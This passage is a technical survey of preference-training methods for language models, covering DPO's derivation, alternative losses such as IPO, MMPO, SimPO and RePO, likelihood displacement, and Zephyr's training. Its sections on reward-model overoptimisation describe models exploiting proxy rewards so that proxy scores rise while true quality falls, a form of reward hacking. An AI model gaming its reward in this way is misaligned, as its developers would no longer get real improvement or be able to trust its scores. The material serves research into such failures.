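The first judged pairs improved on the SFT model but had no overall advantage over the older OLMo 2 data. Training on them gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 47.5, compared with 35.2 for the OLMo 2 data, but the average of the other eight benchmarks was 1.7 points lower. Increasing the contrast within pairs added two points to the overall average. This fits Melikidze and colleagues' later finding that a pool of only large models produced much worse pairs than a mix of large and small models.

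The Qwen pairs were much better for mathematics, and the judged pairs were better for following precise instructions. Combining them gave the best average score, although about two-thirds of the improvement over the Qwen pairs alone came from BIG-Bench Hard.

Adding more programming prompts lowered scores on programming benchmarks, so a prompt's subject did not reliably predict what the model would learn from the pair. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 Qwen pairs, while scores on the 2024 AIME kept rising for longer. The developers therefore tested several dataset sizes. They also limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected completions to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, because both the judge and the larger Qwen model favoured long answers. The final Instruct dataset contained about 260,000 pairs.

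### Correct answers and coherent reasoning

When pairs are built by model size alone, it is unclear which differences within them are useful. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decomposing the Delta*, using Nemotron-8B, an open reasoning model from NVIDIA, on mathematical reasoning. They distinguish the difference in ability between the two generators from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair.

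They first confirmed that the basic method works for reasoning. They used DPO to train Nemotron-8B to prefer answers from s1-7B over answers from s1-3B, a smaller model in the same family of open reasoning models. This improved Nemotron-8B about as much as using DPO to train it to prefer correct over incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B answers made Nemotron-8B worse.

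The team then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores changed little, but scores on science questions and programming rose steadily, even though all the training problems were mathematical. This experiment can't separate the effect of better chosen answers from the effect of a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers, because both increased together.

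To test how much correct answers matter, Lee and colleagues took solutions to the same 3,500 problems from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and paired them in four ways. Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on mathematics before training on these pairs. All four pairings raised its average, even the one that preferred wrong solutions to correct ones. Preferring correct solutions to wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and pairs in which both solutions were wrong gave the worst, 71.9%.

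Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal comes from the reasoning rather than the final answer. A wrong solution can contain many good steps before an arithmetic error, and a correct one can reach its answer through a bad argument. But reversed pairs also produced a gain, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with which solution is better. Geng and colleagues had found that reversing the preferred model lowered performance. Lee and colleagues' four results also differ by only about a percentage point.

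For a closer look at the reasoning, the team had gpt-oss-120b score each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- Factuality: whether it uses the values and conditions given in the problem.
- Strategy coherence: whether the overall plan suits the problem.
- Step coherence: whether each step follows from the one before.
- Computational precision: whether the calculations are free of errors.
- Signal-to-noise: whether it avoids repetition and irrelevant material.

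They applied these scores to 16,500 pairs, each preferring an s1-32B output to an s1-3B output, and trained on the pairs with the largest gap in each quality. Training on the top 5,000 pairs gave results on hard mathematics within 0.65 percentage points of the 60% achieved with all the pairs. Selecting by step coherence most consistently gave the best results.

Selecting pairs this way requires a judge, which delta learning was meant to avoid, but it lets a developer train on fewer pairs. It is less clear that step coherence is the quality that matters. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence, 87% were also among the top 1,000 for strategy coherence, so the two selections trained the model on largely the same data. The comparison with the full dataset also does not show how well 5,000 randomly chosen pairs would have done.

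## How the training loss widens the reward margin, and losses that limit it

Most of the experiments described so far used DPO. The choice of pairs determines which contrasts the model learns from, and the loss determines how far training separates the two responses in each pair. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin on a correctly ordered pair grows. Several later losses instead set a target or a limit for the margin.

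### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model. In symbols, the goal is to find the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

- x is a prompt and y is a completion.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in answer to x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of writing the same text.
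- r(x, y) is the reward for the completion. The average covers the prompts in the dataset and the completions that π itself writes.
- KL(π, π_ref) is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same completions.
- β (beta) sets the cost of moving away from the reference model.

The first step is to find the best possible model. Both terms are averages over the same completions, so they combine into −β times the average of

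log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

If the part in square brackets were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. Dividing the bracket by its sum over all possible completions, Z(x), turns it into a distribution. This changes the objective only by an amount that doesn't depend on π, so the best model is the one that matches the new distribution:

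π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

One extra point of reward multiplies a completion's probability relative to other completions by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every text the model could write. The second step gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

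The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both completions in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. With y_c for the chosen completion and y_r for the rejected one, what remains is the reward margin, M:

M = β × [log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))]

The last step puts M into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, where σ is the logistic function:

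DPO loss = −log σ(M)

Training needs four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can calculate its log-probabilities in advance, which Lambert says cuts peak memory use by about half. The model being trained does not have to generate any text during training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the known reward. Over 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against reinforcement learning that used the classifier directly. This is good evidence that DPO solves the problem it was derived from, at least when the labels come from the same source as the reward.

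The loss does not include the score gap. In the egg example, A beat B by 2 points and D by 7, but both pairs start with M = 0 and a loss of 0.69. If the model reaches the same margin on both pairs, their losses are equal.

### A push that shrinks but never stops

Each training step changes the model in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, that direction is

β × σ(−M) × [direction that raises log π(y_c|x) − direction that raises log π(y_r|x)]

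The middle factor, σ(−M), is the pair's weight. It equals the probability that the current margin gives to the opposite label.

| Reward margin | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model orders wrongly gets the most weight, and one with a margin of 5 gets about a seventy-fifth of the weight of a pair whose margin is still zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. But the weight never reaches zero, so if many pairs in a dataset differ in the same way, such as the chosen completion being longer, their small updates add up.

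Inconsistent labels would limit the margin. Suppose a dataset contained the pair A and B a hundred times, with A winning 80 times and B winning 20. The average loss would be lowest at M = 1.39, where the predicted probability that A wins is 80%, and a wider margin would raise the loss. But preference datasets usually contain each pair once, with one label. If four out of five people would choose A, the dataset will most likely record only that A won, and the margin that minimises the loss on that record is infinite.

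Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one completion always wins, the model that minimises DPO's loss gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. A higher β lets the model reach a given margin by moving less, but it doesn't set a margin at which training should stop.

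In theory, a separate reward model could also lower its loss by making reward differences infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that in practice developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards finite. The KL penalty can then balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

### When both probabilities fall

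The margin can widen while both completions become less likely. With β = 0.1, if the log-probability of the chosen completion falls by 10 and that of the rejected one falls by 30, the margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 30) = 2.

A fall of 10 in the log-probability of the chosen text makes that exact text about 22,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, the fall lowers the probability of each token by only about 5%, so the model might still write something very similar. Whether it does depends on which other texts gain the lost probability.

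In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen completion's probability. It is benign if the completions that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT, they used DPO to train the model to prefer one word over another, and they repeated this for ten prompts.

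| Model | Chosen over rejected | Lowest probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.03, from 0.99 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.27, from 0.96 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.01, from 0.85 | Mostly "Yes" |

The first two cases are harmless because the model's output still expresses agreement, with only a change in capitalization or a leading space. In the third, training a model to output "No" made it output "Yes".

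The explanation lies in how a language model chooses its next token. It compares an internal vector, which represents the text so far, with a stored vector for each token, and gives higher scores to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction. Training on No over Never moves the internal vector in the direction of the No vector minus the Never vector. Here is an invented example in which the first number stands for agreement and the second for informality:

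| Token | Vector | Change in score after a step of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 |
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 |

The step is (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1, 1). "No" gains 2 points relative to "Never", as the loss requires. But the subtraction cancels most of the disagreement that the two words share, so the step points towards "Yes".

For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. It sums the model's internal vectors over each completion, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen completion's sum. A high score means the model represents the two completions similarly. The team trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. In all three models, the probability of the chosen completions fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in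 groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other did not predict the falls.

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT each write two completions to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than answers. When both completions were refusals, or neither was, a small preference model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs, aiming only to make it refuse. Instead, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

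Both completions were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which rewards a higher probability for the chosen completion, also stopped refusal rates from falling but raised them less. The low-scoring pairs usually contained one refusal and one answer, so a developer might get much of the same benefit by dropping pairs where both completions do the same thing.

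Displacement is probably often harmless in ordinary chat training, since DPO has improved many models despite it, a point Razin and colleagues also make. The danger is greatest when both completions are good and differ only slightly, which fits Geng and colleagues' finding that training a model on pairs of answers from two much stronger models made it worse. On-policy data from a well-trained model can easily contain such pairs.

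### Two training logs

Two public logs show how the margin, the accuracy and the probabilities can diverge in an ordinary run. Hugging Face user sfulay trained the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO twice, for one epoch in *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-ultrabin-high-margin* and for three in *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-ultrabin-high-margin-3-epochs*. The names suggest that the training data were UltraFeedback pairs with wide score gaps. The step counts imply about 18,000 pairs, fewer than a third of the number of prompts in UltraFeedback, but sfulay does not explain how the pairs were selected.

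The table shows results on held-out pairs. The other figures in the logs determine the starting log-probabilities and imply that β was 0.01.

| | Start | After one epoch | After three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.93 | 1.95 |
| Reward accuracy | | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| Log-probability of chosen | About −263 | −334 | −562 |
| Log-probability of rejected | About −263 | −427 | −756 |
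| Loss | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The margin was about twice as wide in the longer run, but the share of pairs the model ordered correctly was only 1.2 percentage points higher. The log-probability of the chosen completions fell by about 72 in the shorter run and 299 in the longer one. The margin grew because the log-probability of the rejected completions fell even more. With β = 0.01, each point of margin requires a difference of 100 between the two changes in log-probability, so both can fall a long way.

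The longer run also overfitted. Its held-out loss was lowest, at 0.54, between about 1.0 and 1.7 epochs, and rose to 0.59 by the end. Meanwhile, its training loss fell from 0.21 to 0.05, which implies an average margin of at least 2.9 on the training pairs, well above the held-out margin. A wider margin can raise the held-out loss even if accuracy improves slightly, because the model becomes more confident about the quarter of held-out pairs it orders wrongly.

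These results come from one user, who did one run of each length and didn't test the models' behaviour. The learning rate fell more slowly in the longer run, so that run isn't a continuation of the shorter one. The margin doubled with almost no improvement in ordering the pairs, but the logs can't show whether the second model was a worse assistant.

### IPO and its fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced DPO's unlimited margin to the way it converts preferences into rewards. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logarithm of the odds, which grows without limit as a preference approaches 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as moving from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss for a pair is

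IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is the DPO margin before multiplication by β, and τ (tau) plays the role of β. The target for h is 5 when τ = 0.1 and 50 when τ = 0.01. If h exceeds the target, the loss rises and training lowers h.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the first wins every comparison. DPO raises the first answer's probability to 100% for every value of β. IPO raises it to 62% when τ = 1 and 99.3% when τ = 0.1, so τ controls how far the model moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this pattern in small simulations with three or four answers, but did not test IPO on a language model.

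In later tests on language models, IPO has usually done worse than DPO. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, trained Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback and measured MT-Bench scores of 6.50 with IPO, 7.40 with DPO and 6.84 for the SFT model. A theoretically sound limit on the margin evidently isn't enough to make a model better, although the result might depend on how well they tuned τ.

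*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out a possible problem with IPO, whose target is relative to the reference model. That model may strongly favour the wrong completion. If it gives the rejected completion a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one, reaching a target of 5 still leaves the rejected completion 3 ahead. Reward accuracy would count this pair as correct because the margin is positive, though the model would still be about 20 times more likely to write the rejected completion than the chosen one. A higher target would fix the order on such pairs but allow more movement on all the others.

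### Soft labels from score gaps

IPO has the same target for every pair. Kim and colleagues' method, margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO), sets the target from the score gap. It first turns the gap into a probability:

p = σ(k × score gap)

The developer chooses the scale k, which Kim and colleagues tuned by accuracy on held-out pairs. The loss then treats the label as correct with probability p and reversed with probability 1 − p:

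MMPO loss = −p log σ(M) − (1 − p) log σ(−M)

This loss is lowest when M equals k times the score gap. With k = 0.3, three pairs from the egg example would have these targets:

| Pair | Score gap | Probability p | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 65% | 0.6 |
| A over C | 5 | 82% | 1.5 |
| A over D | 7 | 89% | 2.1 |

Kim and colleagues compared MMPO with DPO on UltraFeedback and on a sample of SHP, the dataset based on Reddit votes. The table gives MT-Bench scores.

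| Model and data | SFT | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The advantage was small on UltraFeedback and much larger on SHP, where DPO made the 7B model worse than it was before training. This is to be expected if soft labels mainly protect against unreliable preferences, since a few votes can decide which Reddit comment wins in SHP.

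On UltraFeedback, the margins of the two 7B models grew at a similar pace for two epochs. In the third epoch, DPO's margin rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's margin stayed moderate and its score rose. On a collection of existing preference datasets, MMPO also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence in a preference and its accuracy from about 20 to 10 percentage points.

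A simpler method treats every label as equally uncertain. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 on every pair. Kim and colleagues tried this on UltraFeedback with chances of 10% and 20%, and both gave an MT-Bench score of 7.12, below ordinary DPO. Limiting the margin didn't help by itself in this test, so MMPO may have worked because it used the information in the score gaps.

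Another option is to drop pairs with small gaps and use ordinary DPO on the rest. On SHP, raising the minimum gap steadily improved the score, from 6.49 with all pairs to 7.08 with the 57% that had the widest gaps. On UltraFeedback, every filter lowered the score. Removing only the ties, 6% of the pairs, reduced it from 7.40 to 6.93. Tied pairs seem unlikely to be that valuable, so part of the drop is probably variation between training runs. If so, the 0.13 difference in score between DPO and MMPO on the same data is also weak evidence that one method is better.

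MMPO also depends more heavily on the judge's scores than DPO does. Argilla found that some poor completions in UltraFeedback had a score of 10. If an error like that reversed a pair, MMPO would give the pair a high target as well as the wrong label.

### SimPO's target and RePO's cut-off

SimPO, which appeared in 2024, changes the margin itself. It drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, write its loss as

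SimPO loss = −log σ(β × (D − γ))

D is the chosen completion's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, and γ (gamma) is the target margin. Averaging matters because every extra token lowers a text's total log-probability. If a 400-token completion has a total of −400 and a 100-token one has −120, the shorter text has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher average, −1.0 against −1.2. With the longer text as the chosen completion, SimPO's D would be 0.2.

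The word "target" is slightly misleading, because the loss keeps widening a pair's margin after it reaches γ. With β = 10 and γ = 0.3, the settings Wu and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B, a pair's weight is 0.95 at D = 0, 0.5 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.6. The high β makes the weight fall steeply once a pair passes the target, but as in DPO, it never reaches zero.

Wu and colleagues' own method, RePO, replaces this curve with a cut-off:

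RePO loss = γ − D if D is below γ, and 0 otherwise

RePO gives the same weight to every pair whose margin is below the cut-off and no weight to the rest. It is the limit of SimPO as β goes to infinity. The margin of a pair above the cut-off can still change, because training on other pairs changes the same model. With γ = 0.4, the share of pairs above the cut-off rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of a 467-step run.

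The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two Llama columns are for the same starting model, but with different reward models used to label the pairs.

| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, newer labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.0% | 24.0% | 19.0% | 48.7% |
| IPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 22.3% | 62.6% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
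| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

SimPO beat DPO in every column, but on Arena-Hard it was behind in two of the four settings, by 1.0 and 1.6 points. It also differs from DPO in three ways, so the comparison can't show how much the target margin contributed. IPO beat DPO only on Mistral.

Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the cut-off's effect by adding it to DPO while keeping the reference model. One version kept DPO's weighting for pairs below the cut-off and ignored pairs above it. On Llama 3 with the newer labels, this version raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 48.2% to 50.8% and the Arena-Hard score from 35.2% to 37.2%. On Gemma 2, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 70.4% to 71.8% and the Arena-Hard score from 58.8% to 65.7%. The gains suggest that ignoring pairs the model already separates well does DPO little harm and may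 improve it.

Wu and colleagues tried six values of the cut-off γ, from 0 to 1. As γ increased, the average margin kept rising, but win rates rose at first and then fell. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during an epoch worked better than keeping it high, probably because a strong training signal helps early on and overfitting is more likely later.

### Targets that change with the model's own margin

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair its own target, which changes as the model learns. Their method, γ-PO, uses the loss

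γ-PO loss = −log σ(M − γᵢ)

where M can be DPO's margin or SimPO's, and γᵢ is the target for pair i. At each step, the method raises the target for pairs that the model already separates widely and lowers it for pairs with small margins. A penalty keeps the targets from moving too far from equal values.

γ-PO is based on the idea that a wide margin means the label is probably reliable, while a small one may mean the two completions are about equally good. For small changes in the target, it works approximately like MMPO's soft labels, with more uncertainty on pairs with small margins. But MMPO's uncertainty comes from the labeller's scores, while γ-PO's comes from the model being trained.

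Sun, Wu and colleagues added their method to SimPO and tested it on four models. Qwen 2.5 7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.1% to 39.0%, though its ordinary win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. Mistral 7B's Arena-Hard score rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

RePO stops training on pairs with wide margins, while γ-PO trains on them harder, yet both improved on SimPO. They may be addressing different problems. Lowering the target on pairs with small margins reduces the influence of doubtful labels, and is consistent with Gao, Li and colleagues' finding that leaving out pairs that were difficult for a model improved the result. Reducing the influence of doubtful labels this way doesn't require a higher target on the other pairs.

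Raising the target risks reinforcing a shortcut the model has learned, such as preferring the longer completion. If the shortcut separates a pair early, γ-PO would treat the wide margin as a sign of a reliable label and push the model further in the same direction. The labeller's score gap at least does not depend on what the model has just learned.

### When a target margin helps

"Target margin" can mean two nearly opposite things. In SimPO, γ-PO and the margin term that Meta used for Llama 2's reward models, the loss subtracts the target from the margin before applying the logistic function. Offset DPO does the same with DPO's margin and sets the target by the strength of the preference. In IPO, MMPO and RePO, the target is the point at which the loss stops widening a pair's margin.

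The difference is clearest when all the losses use the same margin and a target of 2. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin wider, with negative numbers where it pushes the margin narrower. The losses have different scales, so only the changes along each row are meaningful.

| Loss | M = 0 | M = 2 | M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| DPO with 2 subtracted from M | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
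| Soft label with p = 88% | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Cut-off, as in RePO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a target from M strengthens the push at every margin, and at M = 5 makes it about seven times as strong as in ordinary DPO. This can help when the preference is clear and the model has not yet learned it, as with the "significantly better" pairs in Llama 2. But it worsens the original problem on near-ties and wrong labels, because their margins have to grow even larger before the push weakens.

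A stopping point for the margin suits uncertain labels better, but it has to be set at the right level. If it is too low, the model stops learning from pairs it could still use, which may have happened to IPO in Kim and colleagues' test. If it is too high, it rarely takes effect, and RePO's win rates fell in that range. A developer also can't reuse one method's target in the other, because the units differ. A target of 0.4 in RePO refers to log-probability per token, while a target of 5 in IPO refers to the whole completion.

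Neither kind of target controls the probability of the chosen completion. A model can reach an IPO target of 5 by lowering the chosen completion's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 15. Razin and colleagues observed this drop in the chosen completion's probability, called likelihood displacement, with both IPO and DPO. To prevent it, a developer has to act on the chosen completion directly, for example by adding an SFT term, or choose pairs whose completions differ more clearly.

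## When a wider margin stops improving the model

A limit on the margin helps only if it takes effect near the point where further training starts to make the model worse. Finding that point requires measuring quality many times during training, which would be expensive with paid human judges. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model instead of people.

### A gold reward model and its proxies

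"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as its "gold" reward model. The gold model scored both completions in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen. They used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter chat model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score defines true quality in this setup, so if the proxy's score rises and the gold score doesn't, the proxy is wrong.

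The team tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model generates n completions and the proxy selects the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n changes the distribution of final answers without changing the model's weights. The KL divergence from the original distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the curves are:

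best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. However, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

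The table, calculated from the formulas, shows how much of the largest possible gain remains if training stops too early or too late.

| KL divergence compared with the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Both methods lose fairly little of their gain at half or twice the best KL divergence. At four times the best value, best-of-n has lost all of its gain. The two columns use different scales because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score.

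Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the shape. One is noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, about half of any gain in the proxy's score is real and the rest is luck. This makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's, but under simple assumptions about the noise it can't make the gold score fall.

They attribute the fall mainly to completions unlike any in the proxy's training data. A feature that correlates with quality in ordinary completions may stop doing so in extreme ones, and the training data has no examples that would correct the proxy's scores there. The model that learned to prefer three bold headings to two and then wrote 81 had a similar problem.

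Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed the same for every proxy size and b shrank as the proxies grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The size of the chat model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the smaller one because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

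A KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the gold model and the proxies share an architecture and the gold model's mistakes count as true quality. If real labellers favour answers that only appear correct, a chat model can learn to exploit that too, and this design can't detect it.

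### How the peak grows with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 completions per prompt.

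The highest gold score grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Raising the score again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 150 million comparisons if it follows the plain logarithm, and about 1.2 billion if it follows the square root. The trend held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

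The theory also suggests how far to optimise. The KL divergence should grow in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the dataset justifies an increase of only about 0.7 nats. But the experiments selected or reweighted completions from a fixed chat model instead of training one, and reinforcement learning may increase the KL divergence much faster.

### The same hump in DPO

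DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, so it isn't obvious that the same curve should appear. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch after SFT. For each size they used seven values of beta and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. The SLiC loss is 1 − M while the reward margin M is below 1 and zero after that, so it stops widening a pair's margin once the margin reaches 1.

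GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. Under all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a low beta did best after about a quarter of the epoch, or roughly 180 training steps at the team's batch size. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those steps, so most of the training at the full learning rate made these models worse.

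The smallest model drifted further than the larger ones at the same beta, and it began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the chat model made little difference. But in DPO the model being trained also serves as its own reward model, so a larger model is a larger proxy too, and larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation.

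IPO's fixed target appears to have helped here, although IPO has often produced weaker chat models than DPO in other tests. SLiC's results were similar to DPO's despite its cut-off, so evidently a model can keep drifting even after the loss stops widening each pair's margin.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. The fit is therefore good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases, but only weak evidence for their formula. With only 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which makes any single peak hard to locate. The overall pattern is more secure because it appeared under all three losses and again when the team trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's data.

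### Why the labelled pairs don't prevent the decline

The DPO loss keeps rewarding a wider margin but places very little constraint on texts outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is then lowest when the ratio between A and B stays where it started. The loss is the same whether the model changes nothing or makes both answers a thousand times less likely and gives the lost probability to a text that nobody compared.

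The team also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside that pair. This is an exaggerated case, but preference datasets for chat models also cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers.

Some drop in the probability of the chosen completions may be necessary. In the summary experiments, win rates improved at first while this probability fell, and worsened only after it had fallen further. A developer therefore can't conclude from a drop alone that the model has started to get worse.

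### Zephyr's three epochs

Zephyr-7B looks like an exception. Hugging Face built this chat model from Mistral 7B, an open base model, in two training steps and without any new human labels (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023).

- **SFT:** The team trained for one epoch on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on the full set made capitalisation errors and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation and filtered the set to about 200,000 conversations.
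- **DPO:** The team trained for three epochs on best-against-random pairs from UltraFeedback. Beta was 0.1, the peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ and each step used 32 pairs.

A run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. The table compares the final model with versions made with a step left out or changed.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
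| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then on the best UltraFeedback completions | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then three epochs of DPO (final model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Without SFT, the model never properly learned the format of a conversation and filled its answers with the markers that separate speakers. Imitating the best UltraFeedback completions made the SFT model worse, while one epoch of DPO raised its MT-Bench score. The first epoch's gain on AlpacaEval was well within the margin of error, so the clearest improvement on that benchmark came with the longer run. The final model scored higher than Llama 2 Chat 70B on MT-Bench (7.34 against 6.86) and slightly lower on AlpacaEval.

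After one epoch of DPO, reward accuracy on the training pairs was perfect. Tunstall and colleagues took this as a sign of strong overfitting and were surprised that two more epochs improved the chat scores. But if SFT had run for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse, and they don't explain why.

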